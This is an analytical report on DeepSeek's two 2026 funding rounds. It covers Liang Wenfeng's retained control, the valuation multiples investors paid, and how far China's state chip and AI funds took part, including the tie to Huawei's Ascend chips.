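Most outside investors had to put their money into a limited partnership that Liang manages instead of buying shares in DeepSeek. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that these investors have no votes and must hold their stakes for five years. A state AI fund got better terms. Tencent, the largest outside investor, had just hired a DeepSeek employee. According to Liu, Liang's most important demand was that no investor hire DeepSeek's staff or encourage them to start their own companies.

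Liang controlled 89.5% of DeepSeek before the round. At the price in the July filing, he would still hold about 82% afterwards, and outsiders would have bought about 8.5% for roughly 30 billion yuan. Since Liang was both the main seller and the largest buyer, only the outsiders' investment is good evidence of what other people thought the company was worth.

He told investors that AGI came before maximizing profit and that DeepSeek would probably keep its best models open, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, which cites the Chinese news outlet Yicai. In the unconfirmed transcript, he also said that companies building large models could never keep most of the profit from AI, because there were too many of them and the differences between them were small. He expected three or four serious competitors to survive in China.

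Some investors pushed DeepSeek to find more ways to charge for its products, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mint published. When an investor asked how he would balance research with the demands of the stock market, Liang reportedly replied that a few hundred million dollars from business customers in 2026 would be a solid base. In the worst case, he said, if technical progress stopped, selling API access could support a listed company. He wanted to build a coding agent first and specialized agents for finance or medicine later.

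In April, one person familiar with the talks told the Financial Times that his lack of interest in business could put off financial investors, and that strategic investors disliked how little he would disclose. This person thought DeepSeek would suit companies with computing power to offer, or state funds under no pressure to perform. Tencent, with its large cloud business, fits the first description. The venture funds that took part fit neither, so the prospect of a listing must have mattered more to them.

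### Paying 430 times revenue

DeepSeek's revenue of 475 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026 comes to about 814 million over a full year. The valuation was therefore

350.88 billion ÷ 0.814 billion ≈ 431 times annualized revenue

This slightly overstates the multiple investors faced, because revenue was rising quickly. At July's rate of $450 million a year, it was about 115. If Liang's "few hundred million" meant $300 million, it was about 170.

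At any of these multiples, investors paid very little for the existing business. Even at a generous 20 times annual revenue, V4's token sales would have been worth about 16 billion yuan, less than 5% of the valuation. Investors paid the rest for models and products that DeepSeek hadn't made yet.

For an investor to earn 15% a year over the five-year lock-up, DeepSeek would have to be worth about $104 billion in 2031, even if it issued no more shares. If it were then valued at ten times revenue, which would be high for a mature company, it would need annual revenue of $10.4 billion. That is 86 times its annualized revenue for early 2026 and would require growth of about 144% a year for five years. Low token prices alone would make that difficult, especially if Liang is right that model companies won't earn exceptional profits.

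V4 showed that DeepSeek could still build a leading open model after losing researchers and with too few chips. For investors betting mainly on DeepSeek's next five years, that may have mattered more than what V4 itself would earn, which was never going to justify $50 billion.

### The second round

Investors had much more information in the second round. DeepSeek began talks within weeks of closing the first. By mid-July it was seeking 50 billion yuan at a valuation of 500 billion yuan ($74 billion), or about 148 times revenue, according to PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Revenue Nears $500 Million as Chinese AI Startup Eyes IPO*. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, give a minimum of 10 billion yuan and a pre-money valuation of at least 480 billion yuan.

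Then the transcript of the May meeting spread online. Liang was angry about the leak, and in late July DeepSeek told some investors that they wouldn't be signing as planned. The talks were progressing again by late August. On 22 October, *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (Zhang, 2026) reported that the round was close to completion. DeepSeek raised about $15.8 billion at a valuation of about $89 billion. Crunchbase's figures, which Sacra quotes, are $15.9 billion and $90 billion.

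If the $89 billion includes the new money, DeepSeek was valued at about $73 billion before the investment, almost exactly what it had been asking in July. Between July and the deal, it had finished both V4 models and released V4.1-Flash, and its annualized revenue had doubled to $1 billion. These successes seem to have brought in more investment without raising the share price. DeepSeek may have kept to the price it had already discussed with investors, but they were willing to buy twice as much at that price.

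The second round's pre-money valuation was about 41% higher than the first round's post-money valuation. In April and May, when DeepSeek had far less revenue, its reported valuation had more than quadrupled in under three weeks. Better models and actual sales raised the valuation much less than the first chance to buy shares had, partly because the first round's price already reflected much of the expected success. After the second round, the company was still valued at 89 times its annualized revenue, but that was about a fifth of the first round's multiple.

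Tencent and CATL invested again after a few months of seeing how DeepSeek treated its investors, even though the first round had locked up their money for five years and given them no votes. Their second investment is better evidence of confidence in the company than their first, which they made when it was hard to get into the round at all.

DeepSeek also plans to list its shares on Shanghai's STAR Market, a stock exchange board for technology companies. In July, Fan and Li reported that it might file in 2026, and Fortune reported that it could list as early as the second quarter of 2027. ChinaTalk later wrote that Liang had pushed the plans back after the leak, so those dates may no longer hold. Liu mentions speculation that DeepSeek could become the largest company on China's domestic exchanges. A listing in 2027 would give investors' stakes a market price about four years before the lock-up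 ends.

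## Why state funds took part, and how far

A state fund that gets almost all of its money from China's main chip fund invested about 1 billion yuan ($150 million) in DeepSeek's first round, or 2% of the total. The chip fund itself didn't lead the round, although several publications named it as the lead investor in May 2026, and it isn't on the published list of investors. State-owned companies invested far more in the second round, but without the special rights obtained by the state fund that invested in the first.

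### The chip fund and the AI fund

The chip fund is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, which Beijing has used since 2014 to finance a domestic chip industry. According to the Financial Times, its third phase raised 344 billion yuan ($47 billion) in 2024 from the finance ministry, local government and state-owned banks, with a mandate to invest in chipmaking equipment and materials. Earlier investments include Yangtze Memory, the leading Chinese memory maker, and SMIC, the contract manufacturer that makes Huawei's Ascend processors. By early May 2026, the Big Fund had not publicly backed any other Chinese developer of large language models.

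The National AI Fund is much younger. Ma and Tan (2025), in *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation*, report that the industry and finance ministries set it up together, with 60.06 billion yuan to invest over 13 years. zhangxinyue (2025), in *China's National AI Fund Signals Strategic Shift from Chip Support*, writes that the Big Fund's third phase supplied 60 billion yuan of this as the only limited partner, an investor that provides money but doesn't run the fund. Guozhi Investment, a state-backed company, manages the AI fund.

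The Big Fund provided 99.9% of the National AI Fund's capital, using about 17% of the capital from its own third phase.

### What a chip fund could gain from DeepSeek

Chinese chipmakers have trouble winning developers away from Nvidia because Nvidia's software tools are better, and those tools keep improving because so many developers use them. A leading model that runs on Huawei's Ascend chips gives cloud companies a reason to buy them. It also tests Huawei's engineers, who have to make a complicated new model design run fast for paying customers. A chip fund might buy shares in DeepSeek to keep it working with Huawei and to help it pay for the chips.

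This argument comes mainly from journalists. Financial Times reporters linked the Big Fund's interest to Beijing's hope that chipmakers and model developers would work closely together. The Next Web inferred that China's answer to export controls now "runs through model capability" as well as chips. Tech Times' *China's State AI Fund Backs DeepSeek in Up-to-$4 Billion Round* (2026) attributes a similar view to unnamed analysts. All three were explaining a deal that didn't happen, in which state funds would lead or at least invest heavily.

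Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the same argument from an American point of view shortly before V4 came out. He said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek's models appeared on Huawei's chips first, because models around the world might then run best on non-American hardware. Nvidia wanted to sell more chips in China, so he had a commercial reason to say this.

Neither fund has publicly given this reason for investing, and no official seems to have either. The Big Fund declined to comment to Reuters, and the National AI Fund didn't respond to the Wall Street Journal. The finance ministry, which administers the AI fund, didn't answer a fax from Bloomberg, according to The Edge Singapore. Exame's *Fundo estatal chinês negocia liderar primeira rodada de investimento na DeepSeek* (2026), which draws on the state-run Shanghai Securities News, comes closest to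 an official view. It credits V4 with opening a new way to develop software and hardware together, but doesn't present this as a fund's motive.

In 2025, a year before V4, Zhang Jianhua of the industry ministry said the National AI Fund would invest throughout the AI supply chain, including in computing power, algorithms, data and applications (The Star, 2025). He singled out robots and other machines that act in the physical world. He also said the fund would "invest early, invest small", which does not fit well with investing in DeepSeek at a $50 billion valuation. But the fund was meant to invest in algorithms from the start, so it could have invested in DeepSeek even if V4 had run only on Nvidia's chips.

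The chip industry also gets most of these benefits without anyone owning shares in DeepSeek. Huawei had early access to V4 before any state fund had invested, and seven other Chinese chipmakers declared support for the model at its launch. A stake makes more sense as a way to influence what DeepSeek does later, or to make money.

### Whether V4 raised demand for Chinese chips

SMIC's shares rose 10% in Hong Kong on the day V4 came out, while MiniMax's and Zhipu's fell about 9%. Shares in Hua Hong, another contract chipmaker, rose 15%, according to 陳 in *DeepSeek註冊資本大增50%！梁文鋒持股從1%變34%* ("DeepSeek's registered capital jumps 50%, Liang Wenfeng's stake goes from 1% to 34%"). SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend processors, so Hua Hong's larger rise suggests that investors were buying Chinese chip shares in general rather than estimating Huawei's orders.

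Some of them may also have misunderstood the news. Gordon wrote that day that DeepSeek had said it used Ascend chips to train V4, but DeepSeek's technical report doesn't say this.

Reports of large orders followed within days. 陳 cites people familiar with the matter who said Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered hundreds of thousands of Huawei's AI chips in total. *DeepSeek V4 puts Huawei Ascend 950PR at center of China's AI race* (Cygnus, 2026) describes the same three companies as rushing to secure the 950PR after V4's release.

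Companies rarely agree on purchases of that size in a few days, so many of the orders were probably in place before 24 April. V4 could still have influenced them, because Huawei had been preparing for the model for weeks and large customers may have known it would run on Ascend.

Huawei reportedly aimed to ship about 750,000 chips of the 950 series in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips of all kinds that year, up from 800,000 in 2025. It notes that Huawei expects the same total, according to the Wall Street Journal. The estimate consists of 750,000 of the 950PR, 430,000 of the older 910C and 320,000 of the 950DT. Mass production of the 950PR began in the first quarter, so Huawei must have planned much of this production before V4 came out.

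Epoch AI also finds that memory supply limits Huawei's output more than demand does. If so, extra orders in 2026 mostly made customers wait longer. The 1.5 million chips would still provide less than 4% of the computing power of the chips Nvidia makes in the same year. To get more Ascend chips made quickly, the Big Fund would do better to invest in memory and chipmaking equipment, as it already does. Demand for V4 would help more over several years, because a new factory is easier to justify when customers are waiting.

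Limits on Nvidia's sales probably contributed more to Huawei's growth than V4 did. Cygnus writes that Chinese companies had relied for two years on weakened Nvidia chips such as the H20. In early May, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia's advanced products still couldn't enter China. A week earlier, it had reported that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia there after a surge in sales. V4 had been out for only a few days by then, so it can't have caused much of that surge. Companies that couldn't get enough Nvidia chips needed an alternative regardless of V4. But V4 probably made Huawei a less risky choice, since DeepSeek was using Ascend chips to serve its own customers.

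The clearest link between V4 and later demand is DeepSeek's own plan to install 160,000 Ascend chips.

### From lead investor to 2% of the round

Four people with knowledge of the talks told the Financial Times that the Big Fund might lead the round. Shanghai Securities News then found its own sources, one of whom said that the talks were real but the valuation wasn't settled.

Later that week, a Reuters source said a different fund, the National AI Fund, was in talks to be a lead investor. The report, carried by The Standard as *DeepSeek could be valued at up to US$50 billion in first fundraising*, describes the Big Fund as the AI fund's main backer. It also mentions the Financial Times' story that the Big Fund was in talks to lead. On 16 May, Tech Times combined the two versions, reporting that the AI fund was leading and the Big Fund was also involved.

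Three days later, Lazarus wrote that DeepSeek had just taken its first outside investment, from the Chinese government, with the Big Fund as lead investor. But the round was still open. By early June, Reuters expected Tencent and CATL to be the largest outside investors, with the National AI Fund in final talks, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek slated to draw $9.5 billion in first fund raising, sources say*.

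The two funds were easy to confuse because the AI fund's money comes from the Big Fund. Some people in the talks may have used the better-known name for both. Or the Big Fund may have negotiated first and then left the investment to the AI fund.

etnet's *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek完成約510億A輪融資，投資方包括國家AI產業基金和騰訊等* (2026) ("DeepSeek completes A round of about 51 billion yuan, with investors including the national AI fund and Tencent") lists ten final investors, citing a company-information service. They include the National AI Fund but not the Big Fund. The Big Fund's only reported involvement was through the money it had already given the AI fund.

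The AI fund's contribution of 1 billion yuan was much smaller than it had first planned. The Wall Street Journal report that Mint published says those plans had at one point included leading the round. At the valuation implied by a luggage maker's stock-exchange filing, which AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* describes, the investment works out as

1 ÷ 51 ≈ 2% of the round

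1 ÷ 31 ≈ 3% of the money that didn't come from Liang

1 ÷ 350.88 ≈ 0.3% of the company

The last figure assumes the fund paid the same price as the investors in the filing. The first figure leaves out any state money in the venture funds that took part.

The Wall Street Journal doesn't explain why the fund reduced its investment. The cost of leading the round may have been one reason. To invest more than Tencent, the fund would have had to put over 10 billion yuan, more than a sixth of its capital, into a single company. Liang also had less need for a lead investor once he had committed 20 billion yuan himself.

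According to TrendForce (2026), the fund was the only outside investor to buy shares directly in DeepSeek, keep its voting rights and avoid the five-year lock-up. It also invested less than the 1.5 billion yuan that DeepSeek reportedly required of others. The money would have covered less than three weeks of DeepSeek's spending on servers and chips, so the company evidently had other reasons for wanting a national fund as a shareholder. The Next Web suggests that state investors can bring government customers and regulatory protection.

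These rights are worth less than they may seem. The fund holds 0.3% of the shares, far too few to outvote Liang. Holding the shares directly may be more useful for getting information, since Chinese company law lets a direct shareholder in a company like DeepSeek inspect its financial reports. The exemption from the lock-up matters little to a fund with a 13-year plan. The lock-up also ends early for everyone else if DeepSeek lists its shares, according to East Money's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) ("Details of DeepSeek's 100-billion-yuan financing revealed").

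### State-owned companies in the second round

State-owned investors provided about 27% of DeepSeek's second funding round, in the autumn, compared with 2% of the first. These figures come from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, as cited by East Money. According to the report, the investors included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions.

| Billions of yuan | First round | Second round | Both |
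|---|---|---|---|
| Total raised | 51 | 105.5 | 156.5 |
| National AI Fund | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Other state-owned investors | – | about 27.5 | about 27.5 |
| **State share** | **2%** | **27%** | **19%** |
| National AI Fund's share | 2% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

The National AI Fund invested the same amount as before, so its share of the money fell by half. After both rounds it owned roughly 0.4% of DeepSeek. The increase in the state's share came entirely from other organizations, including the telecoms companies China Mobile and China Telecom, the securities firms CITIC Securities and CICC, and the insurer China Life. Each invested 2 billion to 8 billion yuan.

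Company records support these figures. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports that China Mobile and a CITIC Securities company each provided about 7.7% of the money in the partnership that holds the new investors' shares. Tencent's 10 billion yuan was 9.57% of that money, according to IT之家. The partnership therefore raised about 104.5 billion yuan, including about 8 billion from each of the two state companies. The other 1 billion of the 105.5 billion came from outside the partnership, which matches the AI fund's direct investment.

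The 27% figure also depends on which companies count as state-owned. East Money lists SMIC and the memory maker CXMT with the industrial investors, although the Big Fund has financed SMIC. It reports that some of the industrial companies each put in 1 billion to 3 billion yuan. If SMIC and CXMT each invested that much and both count as state investors, the state's share rises to 29% to 33%.

State-owned companies invested through the partnership that Liang controls, without the AI fund's privileges. 世界新聞網 reports that outside investors other than the national fund mostly have no votes. Some state investors stayed out because they objected to this structure. The state's 27% therefore gives the government much less say in DeepSeek than 27% of the voting shares would, and the investors behind it didn't act as one group.

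Several state-backed investors had ordinary business reasons to take part. DeepSeek had reportedly hired CITIC Securities to prepare its stock-market listing. China Mobile and China Telecom sell cloud computing and can offer DeepSeek's models to their customers. According to 世界新聞網, industrial investors mainly wanted to use the technology and financial investors mainly wanted returns, though many also wanted to support Chinese models.

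### Sponsor of an alliance or minor shareholder

The second round is the best evidence that DeepSeek's funding had become part of a wider effort to build a Chinese AI supply chain. etnet's *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek據報募資1055億元，最新估值或達6078億元* (2026) ("DeepSeek reportedly raises 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of up to 607.8 billion") reports that the shareholders now covered the whole computing industry, from electricity to chips and devices. They included CXMT, the chip designer GigaDevice and a fund linked to SMIC. SMIC makes Huawei's processors, and Epoch AI thinks CXMT may supply their memory. If DeepSeek spends some of the new money on Huawei's chips, part of it will come back to these companies as sales.

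But a shared interest in selling chips can exist without a government plan. The chip companies had good reasons of their own to invest in a large customer. They invested six months after V4, once DeepSeek's plan for its large Ascend order was public.

The National AI Fund's behaviour doesn't suggest that it was sponsoring an alliance either. It considered leading the first round but then invested a tenth as much as Tencent, and it didn't increase the amount in the second round, although DeepSeek was raising twice as much. The fund either didn't insist that DeepSeek stop depending on Nvidia or insisted and failed. According to Fortune (2026), Chinese media reported in July that Liang had spoken of a reliance on Nvidia's chips, and the fund still invested again that autumn.

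State investment in AI has also become routine. Lazarus cites figures from the research firm PitchBook showing that government-linked investors took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, compared with fewer than 10 a year before 2018. A national AI fund therefore had little need for a new model or a chip partnership to justify buying a small stake in the country's best-known AI company.

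Beijing can influence such companies without owning them. In late April, China's economic planning agency told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American capital without government approval, Lazarus writes. Holding 0.4% of DeepSeek's votes adds very little to that power.

In the first round, the state was a minor shareholder with unusual rights. In the second, state-owned companies became important investors, but mostly on Liang's terms and partly for commercial reasons. The government has done far more for the partnership between DeepSeek and Huawei by financing chipmakers than by buying shares in DeepSeek. After both rounds, DeepSeek had received only about 2 billion of the 344 billion yuan in the Big Fund's third phase, or 0.6%.
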